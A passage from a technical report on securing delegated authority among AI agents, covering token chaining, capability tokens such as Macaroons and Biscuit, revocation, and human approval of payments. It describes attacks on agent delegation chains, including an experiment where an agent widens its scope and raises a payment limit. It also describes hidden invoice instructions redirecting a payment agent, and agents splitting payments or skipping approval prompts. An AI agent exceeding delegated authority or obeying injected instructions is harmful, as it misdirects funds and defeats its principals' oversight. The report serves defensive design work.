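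The remedy is a second token that Invoice Tools obtains for itself and that only the provider accepts. The vendor could use its own service account, but then the provider would no longer know about Alice, and the confused deputy problem would return. A chained grant would keep her name in the request. South noted that MCP had not fully standardised how a server authenticates to the services behind it, and that developers often wrote their own solutions. The ban on forwarding thus rules out one method without providing a replacement that preserves the user's identity.

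Registration is another weak point. MCP let any client register itself with a server automatically, which is convenient when thousands of agents connect to thousands of tools. South warns that an open registration page also produces large numbers of anonymous clients. In a newer approach, the client publishes its details at a web address, which serves as its identifier. Parecki and colleagues note that this creates a shared set of names, so the identity provider needn't keep a separate record of each agent's registration at each application. The approach also shows who controls the address, which gives the server more information about the client than an anonymous registration does.

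### Status and adoption

The general chaining method is nearly a standard. Schwenkschuster and colleagues' draft went through ten versions between February and July 2026 during the IETF's approval process, mostly to clarify the text, and DeCock reports that the IETF approved it over the summer. In August, version 17 still needed its final edit before publication.

The identity provider's version is less settled. Version 04 of Parecki and colleagues' draft, from May, was still the latest in late October, and the working group had not yet sent it for approval. Version 04 added support for applications that recognise users through SAML, an older single sign-on standard that many companies still use. Parecki (2026) told the working group that the changes reflected feedback from several implementers. Version 03 had dropped wording that discouraged programs from identifying the agent separately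 when they request a grant.

The best evidence of adoption is a list of eight entries that Rifaat Shekh-Yusef compiled while guiding Schwenkschuster and colleagues' draft through approval. Keycloak supports the method from version 26.5, Ping Identity has implementations built on existing features, and WSO2 has some of the building blocks. Four entries come from Okta or its subsidiary Auth0, including an open-source project for MCP, and the last is a basic test site. Parecki, who works for Okta, co-wrote both drafts. The list shows that a company could buy or download the software today, but not how many do or how many outside applications would accept the grants.

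### What is lost at the border

The provider can have some confidence that Alice's company vouches for this request, but it learns much less about what happened inside the company before the request was sent.

In Parecki and colleagues' AI agent example, the grant identifies the user and the agent's registration but omits the optional "act" claim. They leave future extensions to define how an identity provider should check an agent's own token and whether to record the agent in the grant. They warn that a careless extension could let a program combine Alice's valid token with an unrelated agent's token and obtain a grant that overstates the agent's authority.

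If the company does include the list of agents, the provider must rely on the company's claims about the earlier ones. McGuinness's actor profile gives an example in which Alice's travel agent calls a booking tool at another company and remains visible in "act" throughout, but each company still has to decide whose lists to trust. The company may also have good reasons to remove the earlier agents from the list, since they reveal how it organises its work. A provider that wanted to refuse payments that had passed through more than three agents would then often be unable to tell how many were involved.

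Context is harder to carry when the request has to go on to another organisation. Suppose the provider has to call a bank on Alice's behalf. It can't reuse the grant it received, which is valid only for its own authorisation server, so it needs a new one from an identity provider that the bank trusts. Two proposals by individuals would pass on evidence of the earlier steps. *Identity Continuation Assertion for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (McGuinness, 2026) proposes a short-lived signed statement with verifiable evidence of the chain so far, so that a server could issue the next grant without making Alice log in again. This is mainly for applications that share an identity provider. *Chain Delegation for OAuth 2.0 Access Tokens* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) would put a verifiable record of each delegation in the access token itself.

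The state of the agent's machine is equally hard to check from outside. Inside the company, SPIRE inspects the payment agent before issuing its certificate, but the grant has no standard field for the result. The agent's login at the provider proves only that it holds a key. The company could add a claim about the software, much as Schwenkschuster and colleagues suggest passing on the code version when an automated build system calls an outside service. But the provider would still have to rely on the company's description, because it can't inspect the machine itself. If an attacker has altered the payment agent and the company hasn't noticed, the company's server will sign the grant as usual.

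## How can authority shrink as one agent delegates to another?

In the designs described so far, only an authorisation server or a token service can narrow a token. If the document agent only needs to read one invoice, Alice's assistant has to ask a server for a new token or hand over one that permits more. Other designs let the holder narrow a token without contacting a server.

### The subset rule

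All of these designs try to satisfy one requirement, called attenuation:

Scope(i+1) ⊆ Scope(i)

Scope(i) is the set of actions that the agent at position i in the chain may take under the delegation. The formula means that no agent may receive authority that the agent delegating to it did not have. For Alice's invoice, the scopes could be:

| Agent | Who delegated to it | What it may do |
|---|---|---|
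| Assistant | Alice | Read invoice 4471, and pay supplier 88 up to €1,200 for it |
| Document agent | Assistant | Read invoice 4471 |
| Payment agent | Assistant | Pay supplier 88 up to €1,200 for invoice 4471 |

The rule applies to each handover separately. The document agent can't pay and the payment agent can't read the invoice, but neither delegated to the other, so the rule doesn't apply between them. If the document agent passes the scan to a text-recognition agent, that agent may at most read invoice 4471.

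If every handover obeys the rule, the last agent can't have more authority than Alice delegated, however long the chain is. *Access Control for Agentic AI* (2026) proves a version of this that also covers obligations, such as recording every payment. A delegate may have fewer capabilities than its delegator but not fewer obligations. The proof is a short induction, but meeting its assumptions is harder. The token must contain the actual limits, not just a label such as "payments", the component that enforces the limits must be able to evaluate them, and two delegates must not be able to claim the same part of a shared limit.

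A service can check who took part without checking this rule. The payment service could confirm that the request went from Alice to the assistant to the payment agent, yet fail to detect that the assistant had added permission to edit bank details. *Bounded Agents* makes a similar criticism of token exchange, where nested "act" entries record the chain but no infrastructure computes a smaller scope at each handover.

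The rule doesn't guarantee least privilege either. It allows the two scopes to be equal, so an assistant that passes on all the authority it received complies. It also doesn't restrict how permissions are combined. In an example from *Bounded Agents*, a token permits reading documents and sending email, and nothing in it stops the agent from emailing a confidential document to an outsider.

### Macaroons

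A capability token states what its holder may do, and the holder can add restrictions but not remove them. *Macaroons* (Birgisson, Politz and colleagues, 2014) introduced an influential design that relies on HMAC, a function that combines a secret key and a message into a short code. Only someone with the key can produce the right code, and nobody can work back from the code to the key.

Suppose the payment service issues macaroons and has a secret root key K. It makes one for Alice's payments, and the assistant then narrows it:

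```
s0 = HMAC(K,  "macaroon 7731")
s1 = HMAC(s0, "account = alice")
s2 = HMAC(s1, "invoice = 4471")
s3 = HMAC(s2, "amount <= 1200")
```

Each code serves as the key for the next line. The restrictions are called caveats.

1. The payment service computes s0 and s1. It gives the assistant the identifier "macaroon 7731", the first caveat and s1, but not K or s0.
2. The assistant adds the caveats for the invoice and the amount. It can compute s2 and s3 itself because it has s1.
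3. The assistant sends the payment agent the identifier, all three caveats and s3. It keeps s1 and s2 to itself.
4. The payment agent sends the macaroon with its payment request.
5. The payment service uses the identifier to find K, recomputes all four codes and compares the last one with s3. It then tests the request against every caveat.

To delete the €1,200 limit, the payment agent would have to present s2, which it never received and can't derive from s3. It would also need s2 to change the limit to €9,000. The agent can add a new caveat, "amount <= 9000", and compute a valid code for it, but a €9,000 request would still fail the €1,200 caveat.

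With a macaroon, the service only tests the request against each caveat. Adding a caveat can only cause more refusals, so the service never has to decide whether one permission is narrower than another. Rich Authorization Requests needed a special comparison rule for each type of permission. The service also refuses a request if it can't evaluate one of the caveats.

A caveat can also require evidence from a third party. The assistant could add "the accounts system confirms that invoice 4471 is still approved". The payment agent would then have to fetch a second macaroon from the accounts system, valid for perhaps a minute, and send both. The assistant needs an existing relationship with the accounts system, but the payment service does not. This would help if the approval expired after the invoice was read but before it was paid.

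The main weakness is that checking a macaroon requires K. If the ledger and the bank connector also check macaroons, they must hold K, and anyone with K can create a macaroon for any amount. Birgisson and colleagues acknowledge that only the target service can verify this kind of macaroon, and outline a public-key variant. Macaroons are also bearer tokens, although a caveat can restrict use to a particular network address or device.

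### Biscuit

Biscuit replaces the shared secret with public-key signatures, so a service can check a token without being able to create one. Its specification, *Biscuit, a bearer token with offline attenuation and decentralized verification*, describes a token as a series of blocks. The first, the authority block, grants rights, and later blocks add restrictions. Alice's payment would work as follows.

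1. The company's authorisation server writes an authority block with the right to read and pay invoice 4471. It generates a throwaway key pair, puts the public key in the block, and signs the block with its own root private key. The token contains the signed block and the throwaway private key.
2. The assistant writes a second block with the check "amount ≤ 1200". It generates another throwaway pair, adds the new public key, and signs the block with the private key that came with the token.
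3. The assistant replaces the old private key in the token with the new one and sends the token to the payment agent.
4. The payment service uses the server's root public key to verify the first block. The public key in that block verifies the second, and so on to the end. The service also checks that the private key in the token matches the last public key.
5. The service adds the details of the request and tests them against every check in every block.

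The payment agent can't remove the second block, because a token ending at the first block needs the private key that the assistant took out. An agent can also seal the token by replacing the private key with a final signature, after which nobody can add blocks.

Biscuit uses a version of Datalog, a language of facts and logical rules, to express rights and checks. A later block may have a valid signature and contain a new fact, such as "the holder may edit bank details". This false right has no effect because, by default, the service's own rules only use facts from the authority block and the service itself. However, a service can choose to trust blocks signed by a particular outside party, and such a block can expand the token's rights. A careless choice of trusted parties would therefore undo the guarantee that later blocks cannot add rights.

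Clever Cloud, the hosting company that introduced the design, explains the choice of language in *Biscuit, the foundation for your authorization systems* (2021). A macaroon's caveat is a string of bytes, so every developer must invent a way to write and test conditions. A common language avoids this but makes the verifier more complicated. The Eclipse Foundation, which now hosts the project, lists versions in Rust, Java, Haskell, Python and JavaScript.

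The throwaway keys leave no record of who added a restriction, so the payment service can verify that the amount was limited to €1,200 but not that the assistant set the limit.

### Invocation-bound capability tokens

In *AIP*, Sunil Prakash adds named agents to Biscuit. The result is the Invocation-Bound Capability Token, which combines an agent's identity, its narrowed authority and a record of the delegation. It has three kinds of block:

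- **Authority:** the person or system that starts the task signs this block. It sets the permitted tools, a budget, an expiry time and the maximum number of delegations (three by default).
- **Delegation:** each agent that delegates adds one, naming itself and the recipient. The block gives the narrower permissions and a reason for the delegation, which must not be empty.
- **Completion:** the agent that did the work can record its cost and a fingerprint of the result.

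In Prakash's example, an orchestrating agent starts with access to every tool and a budget of $5. It lets a research agent search, browse and spend up to $0.50, and the research agent lets a short-lived subagent search and spend up to $0.10. The subagent reports spending $0.03. That figure is its own claim unless the delegator or an outside party checks it and adds a signature.

The narrowing is only partly a cryptographic guarantee, though Prakash describes it as one. The signatures stop an agent from removing an earlier restriction, but a wider request fails because the verifier evaluates the restrictions in all the blocks together. A verifier that skipped this step would accept the wider request.

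The token also has a simpler form for cases with only one step, a single signed statement that an agent can't narrow. The paper's best-known speed, 0.049 milliseconds to verify a token in Rust, is for this form. The chained form took 0.188 ms with no delegations and 0.745 ms with five. In ten runs with the Gemini 2.5 Flash model, creating, delegating and verifying tokens took 2.35 ms out of about 2.7 seconds. All the tests ran on one laptop, but even if a production system were ten times slower, the tokens would add little to the model's own delay.

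Prakash also tried six attacks 100 times each, and the verifier rejected all 600 attempts:

| Attack | Invocation-bound token | Ordinary signed token |
|---|---|---|
| Using a tool that nobody delegated | Rejected | Rejected |
| Delegating more times than allowed | Rejected | Accepted |
| Using an expired token | Rejected | Rejected |
| Using a token signed with the wrong key | Rejected | Rejected |
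| Delegating without giving a reason | Rejected | Accepted |
| Altering the token | Rejected | Rejected |

This is decent evidence that the software implements its rules, but the test is better described as six attacks than 600, because the software should give the same answer each time and repeating an attack adds little. The two attacks that only the new token stopped break rules that ordinary tokens don't have. The rule about reasons is also weak, because an agent can write "task" and pass. In a separate test that is more relevant to the subset rule, Prakash tried 100 times to add tools, raise the budget or extend the expiry time beyond what an earlier block allowed. The Rust and Python verifiers both rejected every attempt.

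The authority block sets the maximum authority that can be delegated, so the design can't help if that block already grants too much. *InterSAGE* (2026), which describes a competing protocol, criticises AIP for relying on a single issuer and missing cases where an operator widens an agent's capabilities.

### When several agents share a budget

Even if no agent receives more authority than the one delegating to it, several agents together can exceed the original limit. Suppose Alice lets the assistant spend €3,000 on overdue invoices, and the assistant gives each of two payment agents a token with that limit. Together they can spend €6,000. Prakash's tokens allow this because the budget in each one is a ceiling on that token, not a running balance.

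*Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) treats the budget as something an agent must give away when it delegates. If the assistant gives €1,500 of its €3,000 budget to each of two payment agents, it has nothing left to hand out. The agents can still overspend if messages get lost. For example, if the first agent sends a €1,500 payment and gets no reply, the assistant may assume that the payment failed, take the money back and give it to the second agent, which spends €3,000. If the first payment then goes through, the total is €4,500.

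The proposed solution keeps the €1,500 reserved until reliable evidence shows whether the payment happened. A timeout alone never frees it. The method stayed within budget throughout formal model checking and tests on two processes that were deliberately crashed. The guarantee holds only if every payment passes through a gateway that enforces the reservations. If the gateway never receives that evidence, the €1,500 may stay blocked permanently.

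### Proposals for a standard format

*AI Identity* found no standard for verifying a whole delegation chain, and several IETF drafts now propose one. Prakash's own draft, *Agent Identity Protocol (AIP)* (2026), reached version 01 in August as an individual submission. *Agent Delegation Chain* (2026), from September, keeps the formats OAuth developers already use and adds only the links between tokens and the rules for checking them.

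*Attenuating Authorization Tokens for Agentic Delegation Chains* (Niyikiza, 2026) proposes tokens that list the tools an agent may call and the arguments it may use. On the OAuth mailing list, a reviewer who signed as Neil objected that the parent tokens stay valid when an agent derives a narrower one and that, as far as he could tell, only the last token was tied to a key. An agent at the end of the chain might therefore take the original, broader token and send it back up the chain. Macaroons and Biscuit avoid this because the delegating agent removes the code or private key that would make the broader version usable.

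Tying every token to its holder's key would also work. In *OAuth 2.0 Delegated Authorization* (2026), by Li, Wang and colleagues, the authorisation server binds the first token to the assistant's key. The assistant then uses that key to sign a narrower token bound to the payment agent's key. Someone who copied the assistant's token couldn't use it without the assistant's private key.

### The NTNU experiment on Agent2Agent

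Agent2Agent defines how agents advertise their abilities, exchange messages and track tasks, and developers can extend it. It authenticates only one step at a time, so it is a natural place for such tokens.

Donno and colleagues, at the Norwegian University of Science and Technology (NTNU), used their simulated reimbursement workflow to test what a receiving agent needs to check. In the workflow, a reimbursement client starts a claim, a patient agent writes the authorisation, a hospital agent validates the claim, and an insurance agent decides whether to pay. The authorisation specifies the maximum amount, beneficiary, insurance coverage, treatment and permitted action.

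They built four configurations, each adding a layer to the one before:

| Configuration | What it adds | Median processing time | Message size |
|---|---|---|---|
| C0 | Nothing (the basic workflow) | 0.02 ms | 513 bytes |
| C1 | Signed information about the immediate caller | 1.09 ms | 996 bytes |
| C2 | Evidence of the original authorisation and the delegation path | 3.00 ms | 2,893 bytes |
| C3 | A fresh signature on every request | 5.11 ms | 3,870 bytes |

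The evidence in C2 contains a fingerprint of the authorisation, the list of agents, an expiry time and a single-use number. It is protected by an HMAC, whose secret key is shared by every party that creates or checks the evidence. The signature in C3 has its own single-use number, so an attacker can't get an old authorisation accepted by putting it in a newly signed request.

The team ran 15 attacks:

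- four on the request: posing as another sender, and changing the text, the caller information or the authorisation evidence.
- five on the authorisation, one for each of its fields.
- three on the delegation: adding an unauthorised agent, changing the destination and widening the scope.
- three on freshness: repeating a request, repeating an authorisation and using an expired one.

The software rejected 14 attacks but accepted the widened scope. The team ran each configuration 100 times without an attack, and all 400 runs succeeded. They repeated five of the attacks 100 times each, and the software rejected all 500 attempts. Donno and colleagues note that these repetitions don't estimate how often the system would catch other attacks.

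The successful attack added "approve_reimbursement" to the authority that the patient agent passed to the hospital. The verifier checked that the expected agents appeared in the right order and that the path ended at the insurer, but it never compared one agent's scope with the next agent's. The test covered only the path check. In the full system, an attacker without the shared key couldn't have changed the evidence undetected.

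A second experiment, outside the 15, gave the attacker that key. The attacker was the hospital agent, a legitimate participant with both its own signing key and the shared one. It changed the maximum from €120 to €9,000, recomputed the fingerprint and the HMAC, and signed a new request. Every check passed, including the insurer's. The HMAC only proved that someone with the shared key had produced the evidence.

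The capability tokens described above should prevent both failures, though nobody tested them in this workflow:

| Failure | Macaroon | Biscuit or Prakash's chained token |
|---|---|---|
| Widening the scope | Prevented, because caveats can't add permissions | Prevented, because a later block can't add rights by default |
| Raising €120 to €9,000 | Prevented only if the hospital doesn't have the root key | Prevented, because the hospital can verify the token with a public key but can't rewrite the first block |

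Macaroons and the prototype both use HMAC, so they differ in who has the key. If the insurer alone issues and checks the macaroon, the hospital can only add restrictions. But if the hospital has to check the authorisation itself, as it does here, it needs the root key and the attack works again. Biscuit fits this workflow better, but its first block would have to come from a party entitled to set the €120 limit, since whoever signs that block can grant anything.

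A smaller change would stop only the second attack. The patient agent already has its own signing key, so it could sign the authorisation with that key instead of the shared one. The insurer would still need to compare scopes to catch the first failure.

The experiment was small, and its path was fixed and known to every participant in advance, whereas real agents may choose their partners during the task. In the full configuration, five per cent of runs took longer than about 13 ms. The timings are a lower bound, because all four parties ran on one Windows computer and the times exclude the network, connection encryption and permanent storage. The lists of used numbers were held only in memory, so a restart would erase them, and the team didn't test two copies of a request arriving at once. The two failures are more informative than the timings, because they follow from the design and would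 occur on any hardware.

### Self-contained tokens or a central service

A central service can issue a new token at each step, as the transaction token service does, instead of agents narrowing a token themselves. The current drafts for transaction tokens let a replacement carry less authority than the original, although *AIP* says these tokens have no rules for narrowing.

| | Agents narrow the token themselves | A central service issues each token |
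|---|---|---|
| Revocation | Services must check a revocation list or wait for the token to expire | The service can refuse the next token, but issued ones last until they expire |
| Privacy | Every recipient can read the whole chain | The service can hide earlier steps from recipients, but sees every delegation itself |
| Availability | Agents can delegate while the issuer is offline | Delegation stops when the service is down |
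| Dependence on a central party | Everyone relies on the issuer's key, but only the first token needs the issuer | Everyone relies on the service's key and its decisions at every step |
| Who decides how much to narrow | The delegating agent | The service |

Working offline is less useful once a company needs fast revocation. Prakash prefers tokens that last less than an hour, and his software has no working revocation check. Biscuit gives every block its own revocation identifier, so a company could cancel the assistant's delegation without cancelling the original grant. Services then need an up-to-date list of revoked identifiers. *AGENTCAP* (2026) checks revocation at every step back to the root and never relies on an earlier result.

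Privacy depends on the token format. Plain Biscuit doesn't identify the agents that added restrictions. Prakash's tokens identify them and include a reason for every delegation, which helps auditors but could reveal a good deal to an outside supplier about how Alice's company works.

Ibrahim and Li prefer their central graph to tokens partly because agents come up with actions that nobody listed in advance. *Subjects, Not Authors* (2026) proposes a compromise for data shared between organisations. Agents pass along a signed chain that shows who delegated to whom but contains no rights. The data owner limits the fields, actions, purpose and number of handovers, and a central decision point works out the rights from the current agreement at each request. If the owner has withdrawn the agreement, an agent presenting an old chain gets no access.

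For Alice's company, a central service is probably better for internal payments. The agents already depend on it, and it can restrict the document agent to read permission. With self-contained tokens, the assistant could pass on its full authority and still obey the subset rule, so ordinary code around the model should narrow that authority. These tokens make more sense when an agent creates many short-lived subagents, or when the chain crosses organisations that share no token service but can obtain the issuer's public key.

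## When is authority checked again, and how is it withdrawn?

A delegation that is right when Alice makes it can become wrong within seconds. Suppose her assistant starts work on invoice 4471 at 09:14:00, and the document agent finds that the invoice is approved. At 09:14:10 Alice's manager learns that the goods never arrived and cancels the approval. The payment agent calls the payment service at 09:14:20, and the assistant reports back to Alice at 09:14:30. Whether the supplier gets the €1,200 depends on when the company's systems check the approval.

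### Three times to check

Tallam compares checking when the workflow starts, each time an agent accesses something, and just before the result goes back to the user.

| When the system checks | What happens to invoice 4471 | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| At the start (09:14:00) | The approval was valid then, so the payment goes through | The company pays a cancelled invoice |
| At each access (09:14:20) | The payment service refuses the payment | The workflow stops halfway, and somebody may have to undo earlier steps |
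| Before delivery (09:14:30) | The payment has already gone through, and the check can only withhold the report to Alice | The check comes too late for actions, and wastes the work behind any result it withholds |

Only the check at each access stops the payment. A check before delivery is more useful when the result is information. Suppose Alice had asked for a summary of a supplier's contracts and lost her right to see them while the agents were working. Checks at each access would block any further reading, but the agents could still summarise what they had already read. A final check would stop that summary from reaching her. Tallam regards the choice as a governance decision, which a company should make for each kind of work instead of accepting its software's default.

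A check at each access helps only if it uses current information. A service that checks only the token won't detect that someone has cancelled the approval, so until the token expires, checking at each access is little better than checking at the start.

### Limits on time and on calls

Companies usually limit the use of withdrawn permissions by keeping tokens short-lived, but a fast agent can still make many calls before its token expires. If an agent makes v calls a second and its token stays valid for T seconds after someone withdraws the permission, it can make up to v × T unauthorised calls. At 50 calls a second and 300 seconds, that is 15,000 calls, compared with 300 for a person clicking once a second.

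The company could limit the number of calls instead. Suppose a token is good for 100 calls, after which the agent needs a new one from the authorisation server. The server refuses if someone has withdrawn the permission, so the agent can make at most 100 unauthorised calls, however fast it works.

*The Bureaucracy of Speed* (Parakhin, 2026) analyses this limit with a model borrowed from computer hardware. Processors keep local copies of data from shared memory because the copies are faster to read. When one processor changes the data, the other copies are out of date, and a cache-coherence protocol determines how the other processors are notified. The paper treats a token as a local copy of a permission, and withdrawal as a change to the original. If an agent may make n calls between checks and has made k when the permission is withdrawn, it can still make n − k calls, which is at most n.

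Parakhin simulated four ways for an agent to find out about a withdrawal, with ten runs of each in three scenarios. The simulation measures time in abstract "ticks". The table gives the average number of unauthorised calls.

| How the agent finds out | Sales agent | Banking agents | Agents behaving abnormally |
|---|---|---|---|
| The server notifies it | 500 | 14.9 | 108 |
| It checks at fixed intervals | 2,400 | 35.3 | 10.8 |
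| Its token expires | 6,000 | 29.9 | 2,950.8 |
| It reaches its call limit | 50 | 32.3 | 16.0 |

The paper's main result, a 120-fold reduction, comes from the sales scenario. One agent made 100 calls per tick and its token had 60 ticks left at withdrawal, so it could make 6,000 calls before the token expired, compared with 50 under a call limit. The reduction follows directly from the chosen settings, and a token with six ticks left would have given a 12-fold reduction. The banking agents worked much more slowly, and the call limit did slightly worse than expiry. In the third scenario, the call limit did 184 times better than expiry, but the token never expired because it lasted 3,000 ticks and the simulation ended after 300.

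Tallam cites the 120-fold figure as evidence that time-based revocation is wrong for autonomous agents. The analysis supports only the narrower claim that a credential lifetime that is safe for a person may be far too long for a fast agent.

Call limits have weaknesses of their own:

- **Several permissions:** the limit applies to each permission separately. An agent with ten permissions and a limit of 100 calls on each could make 1,000 unauthorised calls.
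- **Slow agents:** an agent that makes ten calls a day would take ten days to use up 100. A token should therefore have an expiry time as well as a call limit.
- **Counting:** in the simulation, each agent keeps its own count, which a compromised agent could ignore. In practice the services or a gateway would have to count, and services that accept the same token would need a shared counter.
- **Harm:** Parakhin acknowledges that an attacker could choose the most damaging calls. A single wrong payment is bad enough, so Alice's payment service should look up the approval before every payment.

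More frequent checks also mean more contact with a central service. Parakhin estimates that 2 per cent of calls would need an extra check with a limit of 50 calls, and 10 per cent with a limit of 10. Suppose a company has 1,000 agents that each make 50 calls a second. Together, they would contact the authorisation server about three times a second with 300-second tokens, and 500 times a second with a limit of 100 calls.

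The agents would also depend much more on the server. If it went down, they would all reach their limit within two seconds, so the company has to decide in advance what happens then. If agents may continue without a check, an attacker who can block the connection to the server can keep using a withdrawn permission, but if they must stop, a short outage halts all their work. A reasonable compromise is to let agents keep reading ordinary documents for a few minutes but block all payments.

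### Notifying services of a withdrawal

The authorisation server can also notify services as soon as authority is withdrawn. In September 2025 the OpenID Foundation (2025) approved final versions of two standards for sending these notices, the Shared Signals Framework and the Continuous Access Evaluation Profile (CAEP). The foundation says that until then, services that relied on an outside login provider had no way to receive security updates after the user logged in, although sessions often last for days or weeks.

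Under the framework, a transmitter (such as the company's login provider) sends a stream of events to a receiver (such as the payment service). The OpenID Foundation's *Shared Signals Working Group* page explains that the transmitter can push the events or the receiver can collect them. Each event is a signed token about a user, session or other subject that both sides recognise.

CAEP defines the events themselves. Cappalli and Tulshibagwale (2025), in *OpenID Continuous Access Evaluation Profile 1.0*, list eight types, of which these seem most relevant to Alice's agents:

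| Event | Possible cause | What the payment service could do |
|---|---|---|
| Session revoked | Alice leaves the company | End her session and refuse tokens that depend on it |
| Token claims change | Her payment limit falls from €10,000 to €1,000 | Apply the new limit to tokens already issued |
| Device compliance change | Her laptop no longer meets security rules | Refuse requests from agents on that laptop |
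| Risk level change | Her password turns up in a data breach | Hold payments until she logs in again |

There is no event for a cancelled invoice. The company could perhaps use "token claims change" to report that the authorisation details in a particular token have changed. Otherwise the payment service has to look up the invoice.

The receiver also has to act on the notifications it receives. Kasselman and colleagues recommend that it end sessions, discard stored tokens, reduce privileges or re-evaluate its policy. Their draft forbids continued use of a stored decision or token that a notification has invalidated. But the draft does not require services to subscribe, and a service that has not subscribed will accept the old token until it expires.

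Withdrawal notifications take time to arrive, so an agent making 50 calls a second can make 100 unauthorised calls during a two-second delay. Some notifications may never arrive, so tokens still need expiry times. Parakhin adds that a server that waits for every agent to confirm a withdrawal can get stuck if one agent is offline.

The OpenID Foundation says companies including Apple, IBM and Okta have adopted these protocols, but products from different makers may not yet work together smoothly. The foundation's *CAEP Interoperability Profile* (2026) sets minimum features for three of the events: session revoked, credential change and device compliance change. It doesn't cover token claims change, the event that would best suit a reduced payment limit. The profile isn't final. The foundation's *Public Review Period for Proposed OpenID CAEP Interoperability Profile Final Specification* (2026)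 reports that the working group decided on 15 September to make changes and restart the reviews.

*Global Token Revocation* (Parecki, 2026) proposes a standard request for an authorisation server to revoke all of a user's tokens and make the user log in again. That would suit an emergency such as a stolen account. It would be excessive for one cancelled invoice, because it would stop everything else Alice's agents were doing.

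### What a withdrawal can still stop

Withdrawing Alice's delegation to the assistant should also end the payment agent's token, which the authorisation server derived from it. The server can do this only if it has recorded which token came from which. If the payment agent also works for Ben, withdrawing Alice's delegation should leave Ben's intact. Zhou and Zhang describe a system called VERA that handles this with a graph of delegations, in which a shared agent keeps its access as long as at least one independent path of authorisation remains.

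Zhou and Zhang point out that the effect of a withdrawal depends on how far the work has progressed:

| Stage | What the company can do |
|---|---|
| The payment is waiting in a queue | Check the approval again before sending it, and drop the job |
| The payment service has accepted the request | Ask the service to cancel it, since revoking the agent's token won't |
| The request timed out and nobody knows the outcome | Block retries, and ask the service what happened |
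| The money has left | Ask for it back |
| An agent has read confidential data | Restrict what the agent may do with the data |
| A person has received the result | Tell that person about the problem |

Timeouts are harder to handle with agents than with ordinary programs. An ordinary program repeats the request with the same identifier, so the payment service can recognise the duplicate. Zhou and Zhang warn that an agent may change its plan instead. For example, the payment agent could split the €1,200 into two payments of €600, and neither would match the original identifier. The company therefore needs a record of the unresolved payment outside the agent, and should keep the €1,200 reserved, as in Zhu and Wang's method for shared budgets.

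Sources disagree about whether revocation can reach results that people or agents have already received. In a comment under NIST's August article, Atsign argues that revocation must reach delivered data and says its own product does this. Zhou and Zhang say that revoking access can't recall delivered information, and Parakhin notes that an agent that has read 50 records still has them in its context. Software might stop a recipient from reopening a protected file, but it can't remove what a person remembers or has copied elsewhere.

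Tallam therefore argues that if an agent read data without authority, the company should be able to find every later result that used it, mark those results for review, and correct the permission that allowed the access. This requires a record of which data went into each result, and the search grows with every agent that handled the data.

### Work that waits

A transaction token lasts minutes, but a payment may wait in a queue for days. Storing a long-lived token with the job would let anyone who can read the queue use it, and the token would remain valid after Alice's manager cancelled the approval. It is safer to store a record of the delegation and obtain a fresh token for each step. Suppose Alice asks on Monday for invoice 4471 to go out on Friday:

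1. The authorisation server stores a record that Alice allowed the payment agent to pay invoice 4471, up to €1,200, by the end of the week. The queue contains only the job and a reference to this record.
2. On Friday the payment agent authenticates and sends the reference to the server.
3. The server checks that the delegation is still active, that Alice may still make this payment, and that the invoice is still approved.
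4. If so, it issues a token for this payment that lasts two minutes.
5. The agent makes the payment. Any further step needs another token.

If the manager cancels the approval on Thursday, the agent gets no token on Friday. A thief could do little with the reference, because the server also authenticates the agent. The record needs strong protection, since anyone who can change it can change what the agent may do.

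The system can also recheck the agent's own identity. Kasselman and colleagues treat each credential renewal as a chance to examine the agent's software and surroundings again. If someone altered the payment agent on Wednesday, the system could refuse to renew its certificate before Friday.

*Transaction-Bound Authorization Tokens for Software and AI Agents (SPT-Txn)* (Coetzee, 2026), an experimental proposal by one person, would apply a similar rule to all of an agent's work. The agent would have no standing authority, only short-lived tokens that each cover one declared action. This would limit what an attacker gains by taking over an agent between actions, but every action would depend on the service that issues the tokens.

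### Approval of a single action

Some actions are risky enough that a person should approve them just before they happen. Many agent programs show a box that asks the user to allow the next step. Kasselman and colleagues say that a click isn't authorisation by itself. The payment service has no evidence of the click, and a compromised agent could skip the box. Their draft requires the program to tie the user's answer to a permission from the authorisation server.

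CIBA, the OpenID standard for asking a person on a separate device, can do this, because the authorisation server issues the token only if Alice agrees. But the agent has to start the process. Kasselman and colleagues note that this fits poorly when approval turns out to be needed partway through a task, for example because a service further down the chain flags the payment as risky.

Rosomakho, Campbell and colleagues (2026), in *OAuth Transaction Authorization Challenge*, propose letting that service ask, as in the approach DeCock describes. Suppose Alice's company requires approval for payments above €1,000:

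1. The payment agent requests the €1,200 payment with its usual token.
2. The payment service refuses and returns a challenge, which is a signed description of the payment with a transaction identifier and a reason why it needs approval.
3. The agent passes the challenge unchanged to the program Alice is using. That program checks the signature and can show her the details.
4. The program sends the challenge to the authorisation server, which decides who has to approve. This could be Alice, her manager or an automated policy.
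5. The server asks the approver, while Alice's program checks back every few seconds for the answer.
6. If the approver agrees, the server issues a token for this payment only. It may permit less than the challenge described, but never more.
7. The agent tries again with the new token, and the payment service compares the token with the request.

In the draft's examples, the challenge lasts five minutes and the token lasts two. For payments, the service should accept each token only once. It should also look up the invoice again, in case the manager cancels it after the approval.

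The signed description stops the agent from misreporting the payment, but the agent can still request a bad one. If hidden instructions in an invoice make the agent request a transfer to an attacker's account, the challenge will show that account accurately, and Alice has to notice that it's wrong. The draft is also at an early stage, as version 00 appeared in June 2026 as an individual submission. Both the agent and the service need new software to use it.

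### Approval fatigue

The protection depends on people reading what they approve, so NIST's warning about clicking "allow" by reflex also applies here. NIST adds that a reflexive approval no longer shows that anyone accepted responsibility. An approver might also get used to answering whatever an agent asks. NIST notes that agents can ask for passwords through MCP's feature for requesting user input, despite the protocol's warning against it.

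The warning is plausible, but NIST supports it by comparison with repeated login prompts and gives no figures for how people respond to agents. Tallam cites figures from a delegation protocol called AITH, which let 79.5 per cent of actions proceed automatically, blocked 14.4 per cent and referred 6.1 per cent to a person. At that rate, an agent that attempts 1,000 actions a day would produce 61 requests for approval. The figures don't measure how carefully people answer those requests, which a company could test by occasionally adding a harmless fake request with an obviously wrong payee and counting how many people approve it.

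Zhou and Zhang suggest reusing an approval while its conditions still hold, grouping related actions into one request, and asking again only when the agent needs more access or something is unclear. NIST similarly mentions "flight plans", in which a person approves a planned set of actions in advance. Alice could approve a list of 40 invoices with their payees and amounts, and the payment service would then refuse anything not on the list. She would answer one prompt instead of 40, but could more easily miss an incorrect entry. The company should ask her to approve new suppliers and changed bank details separately, since mistakes there are most likely to send money to a fraudster.

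## How are credentials kept out of the model's reach?

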